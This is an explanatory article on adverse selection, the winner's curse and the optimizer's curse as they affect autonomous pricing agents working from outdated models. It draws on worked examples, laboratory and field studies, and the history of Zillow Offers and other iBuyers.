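# Adverse selection against autonomous agents that act on outdated models

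## Adverse selection, the winner's curse and outdated models

Adverse selection occurs when better-informed counterparties (the people, firms or programs on the other side of a deal) accept mainly the offers that are bad for the party making them. The term comes from insurance, where those keenest to buy a policy tend to be those who expect to claim on it, but anyone who names a price and lets others decide whether to take it runs the same risk. Programs now make cash offers for houses, quote share prices, set insurance premiums and, since quite recently, shop for consumers. Each relies on a model fitted to past data that estimates what things are worth. If conditions change and the program keeps acting on the old estimate, its model is stale, and its counterparties may notice before its owners do.

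### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), explained adverse selection using the used-car market. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a fair idea of its quality, but a buyer looking it over does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, which gives owners of good cars a reason to keep them.

In a dollar version of Akerlof's numerical example, cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. The average car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, and every car ought to be sold. Suppose a buyer who cannot tell the cars apart offers $12,000. Owners who value their cars above $12,000 refuse. The rest accept, and their cars are worth an average of $6,000 to them and $9,000 to the buyer, who loses $3,000 per car. If the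 buyer cuts the offer to $9,000, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value falls to $4,500 for the owners and $6,750 for the buyer. At any price p up to $20,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to the buyer. The buyer would always lose a quarter of the price, so no trade takes place.

The buyer was right about the average car throughout, but mistakenly applied that average to the cars whose owners agreed to sell. If owners knew as little about their cars as buyers did, any price between $10,000 and $15,000 would suit both sides.

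The complete collapse depends on the numbers, though. Suppose the worst car is worth $10,000 to its owner instead of nothing. A buyer who offers $14,000 still gets only the poorer cars, but these are worth an average of $12,000 to their owners and $18,000 to the buyer, who gains $4,000 on average. Selection still costs the buyer money, but less than the trade gains. Whether an agent loses money therefore depends on how much more the goods are worth to it than to the seller, as well as on how much the seller knows.

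*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the lemons model to AI agents that hire other agents from public directories, where a buyer can see an agent's advertised skill but not how reliable the agent is.

### The winner's curse

Akerlof's buyer loses to a seller who knows more. A bidder with rivals can lose in much the same way even when nobody knows more. When something is worth about the same to every bidder but its value is uncertain, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Three engineers at the oil company Arco, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described it in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a lease sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They hypothesized that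 a company's estimates can be correct on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical paper, restates and supports this hypothesis.

Bidding on a jar of coins can produce the winner's curse. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, describes an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson in which business students bid for jars of coins or paper clips, each worth $8.00. The average guess of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about two dollars more than the jar was worth. A few extreme bids contributed heavily to that result. But in later experiments with practice rounds and full feedback, inexperienced bidders still made a profit in only 17% of their first nine auctions, and about 40% of them went bankrupt. Evidence from real auctions is less clear.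 Kagel points out that oil companies may have misjudged how many rivals they would face on a given tract, or may have used talk of a curse to get one another to bid less.

Kagel calls the winner's curse an adverse selection effect, and in both cases a completed deal reveals something about value. A car owner who accepts an offer values the car at no more than that amount, and a winning bid means that everyone else's estimate supported a lower one. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two forms of the curse. In the more severe form, the winner loses money. In the milder form, the winner makes a smaller profit than the estimate promised, which is easy to miss in a set of accounts.

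How much a bidder needs to worry about the winner's curse depends on whether the value is private or common. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives a charity dinner with a celebrity as an example of purely private value, because what the evening is worth to one guest has nothing to do with what others would pay. Dealers want a raw diamond for what the cut stones will sell for. That sum, the common value, is the same for all of them, so a rival's low bid gives a dealer reason to doubt their own estimate. A house has both kinds of value for a family that plans to live in it, but its value is almost entirely common for a program that buys houses to resell them. The program is therefore in the diamond dealer's position, but it can't inspect what it is buying as closely.

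### When the model is out of date

Akerlof's buyer is uninformed from the start, but a model can also start out accurate and become less so over time. The cause is called distribution shift, a change between the data a model was built on and the cases it is now applied to. *Drift Happens* (2026) separates three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome holds, as when a program trained on suburban family homes begins to receive enquiries from the owners of lakeside cabins. In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, as when more of the houses turn out to need a new roof. In concept drift, the same inputs go with a different outcome, as when a three-bedroom house that would have sold for $400,000 in June sells for $370,000 in November. The categories overlap in practice. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates label shift with a cough, which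 meant little in ordinary times but suggested COVID-19 during the pandemic, and the example fits concept drift equally well. In either case, an agent that sets prices can no longer assume that the same description implies the same value.

A shift in prices leads to adverse selection only when sellers can tell a good offer from a bad one. If every house loses 5% of its value and sellers accept offers for reasons unrelated to the offer's quality, the agent overpays by the same proportion on every house, which is a forecasting error. Suppose instead that since the last update, half the streets in a town have gained $20,000 a house and half have lost $20,000. The old model is still exactly right on average, but owners on the rising streets turn down the agent's offers and owners on the falling streets accept them, so the agent overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys.

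Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* gives a more everyday example from fantasy football, a game in which friends take turns picking real players for imaginary teams. The author missed the draft, so the website picked for him from a ranking that its staff updated only every few days. The ranking was sensible, but his friends, who were choosing for themselves, passed over the players it overrated, including some with recent injuries, so he ended up with them.

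### Four conditions

The losses at issue here arise when four things hold together:

1. An agent makes offers at scale.
2. The counterparty decides which offers to take.
3. The counterparty has newer or better information than the agent.
4. The agent learns late how its deals turned out.

An agent that overpays for one house takes a small loss, but an agent whose rule overprices every house of a certain type will accumulate many of them. The errors are one-sided because counterparties choose which deals to accept. Akerlof quotes an insurance textbook as saying that adverse selection is possible wherever the insured has "freedom to buy or not to buy". If a lottery assigned the deals, the agent would get good and bad errors in the same proportions as it makes them. Sellers also need better information to exploit their choice, since a seller who knows no more than the agent cannot tell the agent's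 mistakes from its bargains. Even then, rival bidders can unwittingly leave the agent with its mistakes by bidding less.

Late outcomes allow bad deals to pile up, though they do not cause them. Full Stack Economics compares houses with shares. A share dealer who finds a crowd suddenly eager to sell one stock can suspect a problem and pull back. A house buyer waits months for a resale, and since every house is different, the pattern may be hard to see even then. What counts as late depends on how fast offers arrive, so a ten-minute delay is long for a program that trades every second.

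None of the four conditions requires a computer. Akerlof's examples include cotton-ginning companies in Iran that borrowed from Teheran banks and lent the money on for the next season. The companies expected large losses from unpaid debts in their first years because they did not yet know the local people. The borrowers chose whether to borrow and knew their own prospects, which the lender discovered when the debts fell due.

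### What autonomy changes

An autonomous agent here means one that commits money without a person approving each deal. Such agents are no longer rare. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that mass-market assistants such as Meta's Muse have brought consumer buying by software sooner and on a larger scale than the payments industry expected, and Mastercard's head of product called it a turning point. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) experiment, AI models traded the belongings of 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals in the main run without going back to the owners for approval.

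An autonomous agent can make a thousand commitments in the time a person needs for one, so it can spend more money before the first result comes back. The uniformity of its errors may matter more than its speed and volume. A single model makes the same mistake about every similar house until somebody changes it, whereas human appraisers make different mistakes and a seller cannot know beforehand which appraiser will come. Nobody reviews the individual case, either. *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) quotes the Stanford finance professor Amit Seru on how much of a home a pricing algorithm does not capture, and mentions local noise, architectural style and whether the neighbours look after their lawns. A person visiting the house would notice most of that within a minute. The seller already knows it, and can profit from what the model misses without understanding the model, simply by recognising a generous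 offer.

Human judgment does not by itself prevent these losses. Thaler describes an exercise by Samuelson and Bazerman with the same arithmetic as the used cars. Subjects bid for a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its current managers, who know the value, and 50% more to the bidder, who does not. Any positive bid loses money on average, but over 90% of the subjects made one, and most bid between $50 and $75. In a follow-up, 69 business students played 20 rounds with money at stake and immediate feedback, and only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

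Professional dealers have had the same problem. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Nasdaq's rules in the 1990s obliged market makers (dealers who continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell) to trade at the size they publicly displayed. American Banker's *SOES Bandits Hurt Market for Small-Bank Stock* describes a dealer with 250 stocks to price. Traders with faster computers spotted whichever quote was lagging and automatically traded 1,000 shares against it, many times a day. Here a human dealer held the outdated model, and most of the automation was on the counterparty's side. Dealers responded by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so customers with no special information got worse prices too.

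### Losses with other causes

An agent can lose money for many reasons other than adverse selection, and the remedies differ. To distinguish them, one can imagine the same offers with a coin toss, instead of the counterparty, deciding which ones go through. This would eliminate a loss from adverse selection but leave most other losses in place.

Unbiased forecast error is the most common source of confusion. Every pricing model values some houses too high and others too low. In Kiger's article, Seru says these errors average out across a portfolio of standard homes. They make results more variable but no worse on average, provided that sellers can't tell whether the model has overvalued or undervalued their home.

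Software faults can cost far more, and faster. On August 1, 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a router containing badly deployed code that could not recognise when it had filled an order. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and that the firm eventually lost over $460 million. Knight lost this money by trading shares it never meant to trade, not by misjudging their value, and it would have been in trouble even if nobody in the market had known anything special. Some faults do lead to adverse selection, though, such as one that freezes a price feed and leaves a stale quote for other traders to pick off.

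The coin toss is less help with price manipulation, because there the counterparty creates the error as well as exploiting it. A seller who fakes a street's sales records is manipulating prices, not just selecting on the knowledge that the street has lost value. In a civil complaint, the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), alleged that the trader Avraham Eisenberg bought up a thinly traded token on the three exchanges whose prices fed Mango Markets, an automated crypto platform. The reported price rose more than thirteenfold in half an hour, and he borrowed against the inflated value of his positions to withdraw over $110 million. A judge threw out his criminal convictions in May 2025, ruling that the evidence did not show he had made false representations to the platform (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025).

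Weak bargaining, finally, means getting a poor price in a deal that both sides understand equally well. In Project Deal, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 did the selling and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The gap was unusually large (the average advantage to an Opus seller was $2.68 an item), but it didn't come from anyone knowing more about the bike. Knowledge and haggling skill don't reliably go together. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language models bargain with each other and found that the better-informed ones opened more softly and conceded more, so their private information didn't get them a better price. This is little reassurance for agents that post fixed offers, because a counterparty can exploit a fixed offer without haggling.

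## Why the deals an agent wins are worse than its average estimate

An agent that posts fixed offers can calculate in advance how much its counterparties' ability to refuse will cost it. The simplest case is a program that buys houses directly from their owners and has no competitors.

### One seller who knows the value

Suppose a house will resell for V, and its owner knows this. The agent's estimate is V + e + d. The first error, e, is noise that varies from house to house and averages zero. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so its size is less than s about two-thirds of the time. The second error, d, is a bias that affects every house equally, for example because prices have fallen across a town since the last update. The agent offers its estimate minus a margin m. The owner wants to sell quickly and will accept up to u less than V.

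The owner therefore accepts if V + e + d − m is at least V − u. V cancels out, which leaves the condition

e ≥ m − u − d

So whether a sale goes through depends on how wrong the agent is about the house, not on what the house is worth. Owners refuse to sell houses the agent undervalues, so the agent buys the ones for which e is high.

The agent's profit on a house is V minus the offer, or m − d − e. To find the expected profit, we need the average of e among the offers that owners accept. With normal noise, the average of all values above a cutoff c is s × h(c/s), where h(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by the area under the curve to the right of z. Using the cutoff from the owner's decision gives

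expected profit per house = m − d − s × h((m − u − d)/s)

The margin m is what the agent set out to earn. The bias d is a forecasting error that would cost the agent money even if the completed sales were chosen at random. The last term is the cost of selection, which would be zero under random selection. The sum of d and the cost of selection is the error on accepted deals, which is the average overestimate among the offers that owners accepted.

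Suppose m, u and s are each 5% of the house's value and d is 0. The cutoff is then zero, owners accept half the offers, and h(0) is about 0.80. The agent's estimates are right on average across all the houses it makes offers on, but about 4% too high on the ones it buys, so it makes about 1% per house instead of 5%. On a $400,000 house, that is about $4,000 instead of $20,000, before repairs and fees.

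The profit is so small because the owner's choice limits the agent's gains but not its losses. No owner accepts less than V − u, so the agent can't make more than u on a house, but it can overpay by any amount. If owners were in no hurry, so that u were zero, they would accept only offers at or above the full value, and the agent could not make money at any margin.

Few owners know exactly what their house is worth. If an owner's estimate is as rough as the agent's but rests on different evidence, such as a neighbour's recent sale price, the cost of selection falls from 4.0 points to 2.8. It disappears only if owners' decisions are unrelated to the agent's errors.

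### Three ways to turn the profit into a loss

If an agent makes 1% per house, a small problem can turn that profit into a loss. Each row below the first changes only one quantity.

| Change | Offers accepted | Error on accepted deals | Profit per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise s rises from 5 to 8 | 50% | 6.4 | −1.4 |
| Bias d rises from 0 to 3 | 73% | 5.3 | −0.3 |
| Discount u falls from 5 to 2 | 27% | 6.1 | −1.1 |

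Extra noise does the most damage per house, and the agent still buys as many houses as before. A stale model can produce exactly this. In the town where prices rose on half the streets and fell on the other half, d stayed at zero and the whole change went into the noise. An agent that monitored only its sales volume would notice nothing. (The acceptance rate stays at 50% here because the margin equals the owners' discount. With any other margin, more noise would pull the rate towards 50%.)

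A bias of 3 points makes every offer more generous than the agent intended, so more owners accept. Of the 5.3-point error on accepted deals, 3 points come from the forecasting bias and 2.3 from selection. The selection effect is smaller than in the original case because the better offers also attract owners whose houses the agent has not overvalued as much. But the agent now buys almost 50% more houses, and for the first few months its operators could easily mistake the extra purchases for success.

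If owners will accept a discount of at most 2%, perhaps because a rival cash buyer has opened nearby, the acceptance rate drops to 27%. The owners who still sell are the ones the agent has offered far too much. The model is as accurate as before, and testing it on every house in town would reveal no problem.

The three failures affect the acceptance rate differently, but the agent cannot identify the cause from the rate alone, because harmless changes can have the same effects. A model that lags 3 points behind a rising market (d = −3) also lowers acceptances to 27%, but the agent then makes 1.9 per house. If owners become more desperate and will accept a discount of 8, acceptances rise to 73%, as they do with a bias of 3, but the agent makes 2.7. To distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, the agent needs to know what the houses it bought turned out to be worth.

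### Bidding for a company

The house buyer can make a profit if its model is good enough, but bidders in the game from *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) cannot expect to. They bid for the company worth between $0 and $100 a share and, like Akerlof's car buyer, lose at least a quarter of the price on average when a bid succeeds.

*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) quotes a typical explanation from a subject who bid anyway. The subject reasoned that the company is worth 50 on average and therefore 75 to the buyer, so an offer of 65 should leave both sides with a handsome profit. This would be correct if the managers' decision to accept didn't depend on the company's value. Over 20 rounds, only five students learned to bid a dollar or less, and it took them eight rounds on average. According to Thaler, the average bid drifted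 upwards over the last few rounds.

It would be natural to conclude that people who ignore selection always bid too much. The economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman showed that the same mistake can also make them bid too little. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, set out the arithmetic. Let the company be worth anything from X to X + R to its managers, with every value equally likely, and still 50% more to the buyer. A successful bid of b buys a company worth (X + b)/2 to the managers on average, and so 3(X + b)/4 to the buyer. After paying b, the buyer is left with (3X − b)/4. The bid succeeds with probability (b − X)/R, which makes the expected profit

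(b − X)/R × (3X − b)/4

The buyer's expected profit is zero at b = X, where the buyer never gets the company, and at b = 3X, where the buyer pays what it is worth on average. The best bid is halfway between, at 2X. In Samuelson and Bazerman's original game, X is zero, so the best bid is also zero.

A naive buyer correctly works out how often each bid will succeed, but values every purchase at the average over all companies, 1.5X + 0.75R, and so bids 1.25X + 0.375R. Holt and Sherman chose one range for which the naive bid is too high, one for which it is too low, and one for which it is exactly right.

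| Value to the managers | Best bid | Naive bid |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

A slightly higher bid adds only companies worth about as much to their owners as the bid, but the naive buyer mistakes them for average ones. With the first range, the companies added at a bid of $3.00 are worth $4.50 to the buyer, while the average company is worth $5.63, so the naive buyer bids too high. With the second range, the companies added at a bid of $1.00 are worth $1.50 to the buyer, against an average of $1.13, so the naive buyer bids too low. In both cases, the mistake reduces the expected profit from 12.5 cents a bid to 10.7.

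Holt and Sherman's subjects, who faced a computer that sold according to a known rule, erred in the predicted directions and by more than the naive formula. On average, they bid above the formula's $3.56 with the first range and below its $0.81 with the second. A company that reacts to bad purchases by cutting all its offers risks bidding too low, which is the harder error to notice because missed good deals don't appear in any accounts.

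### When rivals bid too

Rival bidders cause a similar loss even if the seller knows nothing. Suppose N bidders want an item that is worth the same to all of them. Their estimates are right on average, and each bidder's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a, independently of the others. All of them subtract the same margin, so the highest estimate wins. The N errors divide the range from −a to a, which is 2a long, into N + 1 gaps. These gaps are equal on average, so the largest error is typically one gap below the top of the range:

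expected largest error = a − 2a/(N + 1) = a(N − 1)/(N + 1)

If errors can reach 10% of the item's value, a single bidder's estimate is correct on average. The winning bidder overestimates by an average of 3.3% with two bidders, 5% with three and 8.2% with ten. An agent with a 5% margin therefore breaks even on average against two rivals and loses money against three or more.

With normal errors, the overestimate grows slowly and without limit as the number of bidders increases. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives it as s times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, where N is the number of bidders. For s = 5%, that is 2.8% with two bidders and 7.7% with ten. Arbuzov also points out that a good estimate does little to help a bidder win. Among ten bidders, one who knows the exact value wins only if the other nine all underestimate it, which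 happens about once in 500 auctions.

When prices have fallen, a bidder with a stale model wins much more often than one with an up-to-date model. Suppose two bidders have normal errors with s = 5, and one is up to date while the other's estimates are still 5% too high after a fall in the market. The stale bidder wins 76% of the auctions and overestimates the value by an average of 6.4% when it does. After a rise of the same size, it would win only 24%. If all the bidders rely on the same outdated data, none of them gains an advantage from it, but the winner pays for the full shared error as well as its own.

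### Oil leases

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, the Arco engineers, wrote in 1971 that since 1950 the Gulf of Mexico had paid oil companies "something less than the local credit union". The companies bid for leases there in sealed envelopes, and they disagreed so much about what a tract was worth that, as Thaler recounts, the highest serious bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million, so the winners could have had the same tracts for less than half the money. The engineers wrote that a company should feel "ill" if it wins a tract against 50 rivals instead of two or three.

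In AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, Capen recalls how the three built their bidding model. They simulated auctions with random numbers because the computers of the time couldn't do the integration directly. They also assumed that estimates followed a lognormal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it, because the bids they saw had that pattern. Capen considered the model proven because it gave reasonable forecasts of how many leases Arco would buy and how much it would spend. Those forecasts are good evidence about how rivals bid, but they don't show that the rivals' winning bids were too high.

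Thaler describes two studies of the Gulf leases that provided evidence on this after the wells had produced or failed. Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen examined 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, at a discount rate of 12.5%. They found that 62% of the leases were dry and only 22% made a profit, even though the price of crude rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which nobody had foreseen when the leases were sold. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau analysed the same sales using different assumptions, including a 5% real discount rate, and concluded that the companies would have made money even without the price rise.

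The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the winners lost money, largely because they differ on what return an oil company should expect. Hendricks and his colleagues also ran a test that depends less on that return. For each of 18 companies or consortiums, they calculated how much it would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a constant while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve of the 18 would have earned more by bidding less. The median best multiple was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15. So most of these companies overbid even if they made a profit, which is the milder form of the curse. The test doesn't show why they overbid, and its results are also consistent with Kagel's suggestion that they misjudged the number of rivals.

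### Laboratory auctions

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the true value and the number of rivals. John Kagel and Dan Levin gave each subject an estimate that was equally likely to lie anywhere within a fixed distance of the true value, so the formula for uniform errors applies exactly. Subjects knew this distance, and could no longer bid once they had used up a starting balance of about $10.

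Thaler reports that subjects in groups of three to five made 65% of the profit that fully rational bidders would have made. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of 88 cents per auction, where rational bidders would have made $4.68. Having more rivals gives a bidder a reason to bid higher, because winning takes a higher bid, and a reason to bid lower, because the winner's expected overestimate is larger. Going from four bidders to seven raises that overestimate from 60% of the maximum error to 75%. The subjects bid more aggressively as the group grew, although rational bidders in these auctions would have become more cautious.

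The overbidding persisted in experiments designed to rule out the possibility that subjects were gambling because they had little left to lose, as some economists suspected. It also persists with high stakes and moderate experience, according to Cohen and Li, and fades only among bidders with a great deal of practice.

Managers of construction firms, who compete for contracts by submitting the lowest price, did no better than students when Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested them in an unfamiliar laboratory auction. In this kind of auction, the curse falls on whoever most underestimates the cost of the job. Since firms that made such mistakes on real contracts would soon go bankrupt, the researchers concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade that did not carry over to the laboratory. They expected the curse to be strongest in new markets and in those where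 participants come and go before they can learn much. A pricing agent that enters a new city faces such a market.

### Bidding wars for houses

*The Winner's Curse in Housing Markets* (Choi, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) tests for the curse among ordinary American home buyers, using about 14 million sales in 30 states between 2000 and 2018. A sale counted as a bidding war if the final price was above the list price. Buyers who had won a bidding war earned 1.3 percentage points less per year when they resold than other buyers did. Over the average holding period of 6.3 years, the difference comes to 10.5 points. The winners were also 1.9 percentage points more likely to default on their mortgages.

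A price above the list price is an imperfect sign of a bidding war, since some sellers set a low list price to attract bidders. To check this measure, the researchers searched the estate agents' descriptions and found the word "deadline" seven times as often in the sales they had classified as bidding wars. They also compared houses in the same postal area that were bought in the same quarter and later sold in the same quarter, so a general fall in local prices cannot explain the result.

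A better objection is that the winners loved the house and were happy to pay extra for it. They moved out sooner than other buyers, which is some evidence against this, but people who have overpaid may have to leave early because they can't keep up with the mortgage. The 10.5 points measure how far the winners fell behind other buyers, many of whom made good money, so most winners probably suffered the milder form of the curse.

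In one model of bidding for a house, each buyer gets a private impression of the house, and its true value is the average of these impressions. Naive buyers assume that everyone else has the same impression they do. With two bidders, naive and rational buyers make the same bids. With three, naive buyers pay more than rational ones would, and with four or more, the average price exceeds the value of the house.

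### Cursed equilibrium

Standard game theory has no room for people who lose money this way over and over again. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, changed one assumption to make room for them. In a cursed equilibrium, players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how far those actions depend on what the others know. A number between 0 and 1, written χ (chi), measures how cursed a player is:

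perceived payoff = χ × (payoff if others' actions revealed nothing about the value) + (1 − χ) × (correct payoff)

Setting χ = 0 gives the standard theory, and at χ = 1 the player ignores selection completely. Eyster and Rabin found that values of χ above zero fit a broad range of experiments better than the standard theory does.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) works through the wallet game, which the economist Paul Klemperer invented. Alice and Bob each know what is in their own wallet, and each knows that the other's contains anything from $0 to $100. An auctioneer sells both wallets together to the higher bidder, who pays the loser's bid. Alice has $30. A fully cursed Alice adds the $50 that Bob has on average and bids $80. If Bob reasons the same way, she wins only when he has less than $30, which means $15 on average. When she wins, she gets $45 and pays $65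 on average. In the standard equilibrium, both players bid twice what is in their own wallet. Alice bids $60, and when she wins she makes an average of $15.

Avery and Kagel ran a version in which each wallet held between 1 and 4. A fully cursed player with x bids x + 2.5, and a rational one bids 2x. According to Cohen and Li, inexperienced subjects bid 1.13x + 2.64 on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the cursed prediction and far from the rational one. Experienced subjects bid 1.34x + 1.99, only somewhat closer to the rational bid.

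The theory fits the company game less well. A fully cursed buyer believes that a bid of B succeeds with probability B/100 and, if it does, wins a company worth $75. Given those beliefs, the best bid is $37.50. Most subjects bid between $50 and $75, so cursedness explains only part of their overbidding.

Charness and Levin doubted that the mistake had anything to do with other people, so they removed the seller from the game. Subjects made a bid and then turned over one of 100 cards with values on them. If the bid was at least the value on the card, they paid the bid and received 150% of the value. They still bid too much. In a simpler version, the cards had only two values, 20 and 119. The only bids worth considering were 20, which gains an average of 5 if the two values are equally likely, and 119, which loses an average of about 15. Many people still chose the high bid. When the researchers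 described the same choices as plain lotteries, about 80% chose correctly. People seem to find it difficult to reason in advance about an event such as "my bid succeeds" and ask what else would have to be true if it happened.

Cohen and Li object that players with enough experience to know how often others accept or outbid them should also have noticed that they keep losing money. Cohen and Li therefore drop the requirement that players predict each other correctly and keep only the assumption that players neglect selection. Their version explains the same experiments, so we cannot use those experiments to decide between the two theories.

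A company that prices houses by software might fit one model to predict what a house will resell for and another to predict how likely an owner is to accept a given offer, then choose the offer that maximises the chance of acceptance times the predicted profit. Both models may be accurate, but by multiplying their outputs, the company treats acceptance as if it revealed nothing about value, exactly as a fully cursed buyer does. Owners reply within days, but resale prices arrive months later, so the company can know its acceptance rate very well long before it learns what the accepted deals were worth.

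### The optimizer's curse

An agent can have the same problem even without rivals or well-informed sellers. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option will tend to be worth less than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked.

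Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. The original paper overstated how fast it shrinks because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the 0.22 they had published, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

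The same arithmetic applies when one agent chooses among N options as when N bidders compete for one. This matters for software because checking another option takes very little time or computation. Suppose a program scans 100 listings, all priced at exactly what the houses are worth, and buys the one that looks most underpriced. If its estimates have a standard deviation of 5%, that house will look about 12.5% underpriced even though its price is fair.

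In a real market some of the bargains are genuine. Arbuzov extends the formula to this case by multiplying the overestimate by the square root of the share of the variation in estimates that is due to error. If true discounts vary as much as the errors do, that share is one half, and the best-looking of 100 houses appears to be 17.7% underpriced but is really 8.9% underpriced. The program's forecast was too high, but the house is still an excellent purchase, and picking the highest estimate was the right decision. The program would lose money if it treated the 17.7% as real and spent most of it, for example by raising its offer to beat a competitor or by borrowing against the expected resale price.

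The optimizer's curse differs from adverse selection because it doesn't depend on a counterparty's choice, and it would remain even if sellers accepted offers at random. But both can easily affect the same purchase, when a program picks the houses it overvalues most and their owners are the most willing to accept. Searching widely also makes small amounts of stale data much more dangerous. Suppose a model's estimates are accurate for 95 of those 100 fairly priced houses and 20% too high for the other five, which are on a street where prices have fallen since the last update. Its average error over all the listings is only 1%, but the house the program picks will almost always be one of the five.

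## Buying houses by algorithm: Zillow Offers and Opendoor

An iBuyer is a company that makes fast cash offers for homes, sets its prices largely by algorithm, and resells what it buys. Opendoor became the first in 2014. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, followed in 2018 with Zillow Offers. It gave up the service in November 2021, expecting to lose more than $500 million on homes it had overpaid for. The episode has become a standard example of adverse selection against an algorithm, but what sellers knew and Zillow didn't probably explains only part of the loss.

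### From estimate to resale

A sale to an iBuyer starts when the owner enters an address and some details online. An algorithm estimates the value from the house's recorded features and local sales, and the company makes an opening offer. If the owner is interested, the company sends an inspector, deducts the expected cost of repairs, and confirms a final price. It then buys the house, repairs it and lists it through the same channels as any other seller.

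Most of the information loss happens at the estimate, because pricing algorithms miss much of what an owner knows. An inspector may find a leaking roof, but a quick visit to price repairs won't reveal that the street is noisy at night. The owner can also ask a local estate agent what the house would sell for. According to Sacramento Appraisal Blog's *Goodbye Zillow* (2021), quite a few agents told prospective clients to sell to Zillow because no one else would pay as much.

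An iBuyer learns what a house was worth only when it resells it. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that iBuyers resell about half of their homes within three months and three-quarters within six. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought about 105 homes a day. At that rate, it would buy over 9,000 more homes in the three months it took to resell half of one day's purchases.

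A company can check the accuracy of its offers sooner by looking at the ones that were refused, because many of those owners go on to sell to somebody else. According to Inman's *Zillow our iBuyer offers are nearly the same as traditional offers* (2019), Zillow examined 3,200 homes whose owners had refused its offers and found that they sold for an average of 0.22% more than it had offered. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer cited a gap of less than 1% as a sign that the offers were "very accurate", a remark that shareholders later quoted in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) against the company.

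This comparison is reassuring only if owners refuse offers for reasons unrelated to the price. If they turn down low offers and accept high ones, the refused offers should be well below what the houses later sell for. In the earlier example, with a 5% margin and 5% noise, the refused offers would be 9% too low on average. If the refused offers are almost exactly right, the accepted ones are probably too high. Rising prices would mean that the offers were even higher, relative to the houses' value at the time, than the comparison suggests, because a house that sells two months after the offer sells in a more expensive market.

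### What the early iBuyers earned

Buchak and colleagues (including Amit Seru, the Stanford professor who described what pricing algorithms miss) studied deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018. The data came from five markets with many iBuyers: Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The deeds recorded more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales. In Phoenix, iBuyers' share of all transactions rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018.

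On average, the iBuyers sold a home for about 5% more than they paid. They bought for 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes in the same postal area and quarter, or about $9,000 less on an average house, and sold for 1.6% more than other sellers. Owners also paid them a fee of 6.5% to 7.5%, compared with 6% or less for an estate agent. The 5% price gain is before the costs of repairs, staff, interest and property taxes. It did not come mainly from a rising market, because general price growth accounted for only 1.5 of the 6.6 percentage points by which the iBuyers' annualised returns exceeded those of other owners.

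Adverse selection would lead iBuyers to buy worse houses, which could by itself explain the 3.6% discount. The researchers reject this explanation because the companies seldom renovated the houses and still resold them at a premium. This is good evidence that hidden flaws don't explain the whole discount, but it doesn't rule them out, because iBuyers also asked 2.3% more than other sellers and were able to wait for a buyer.

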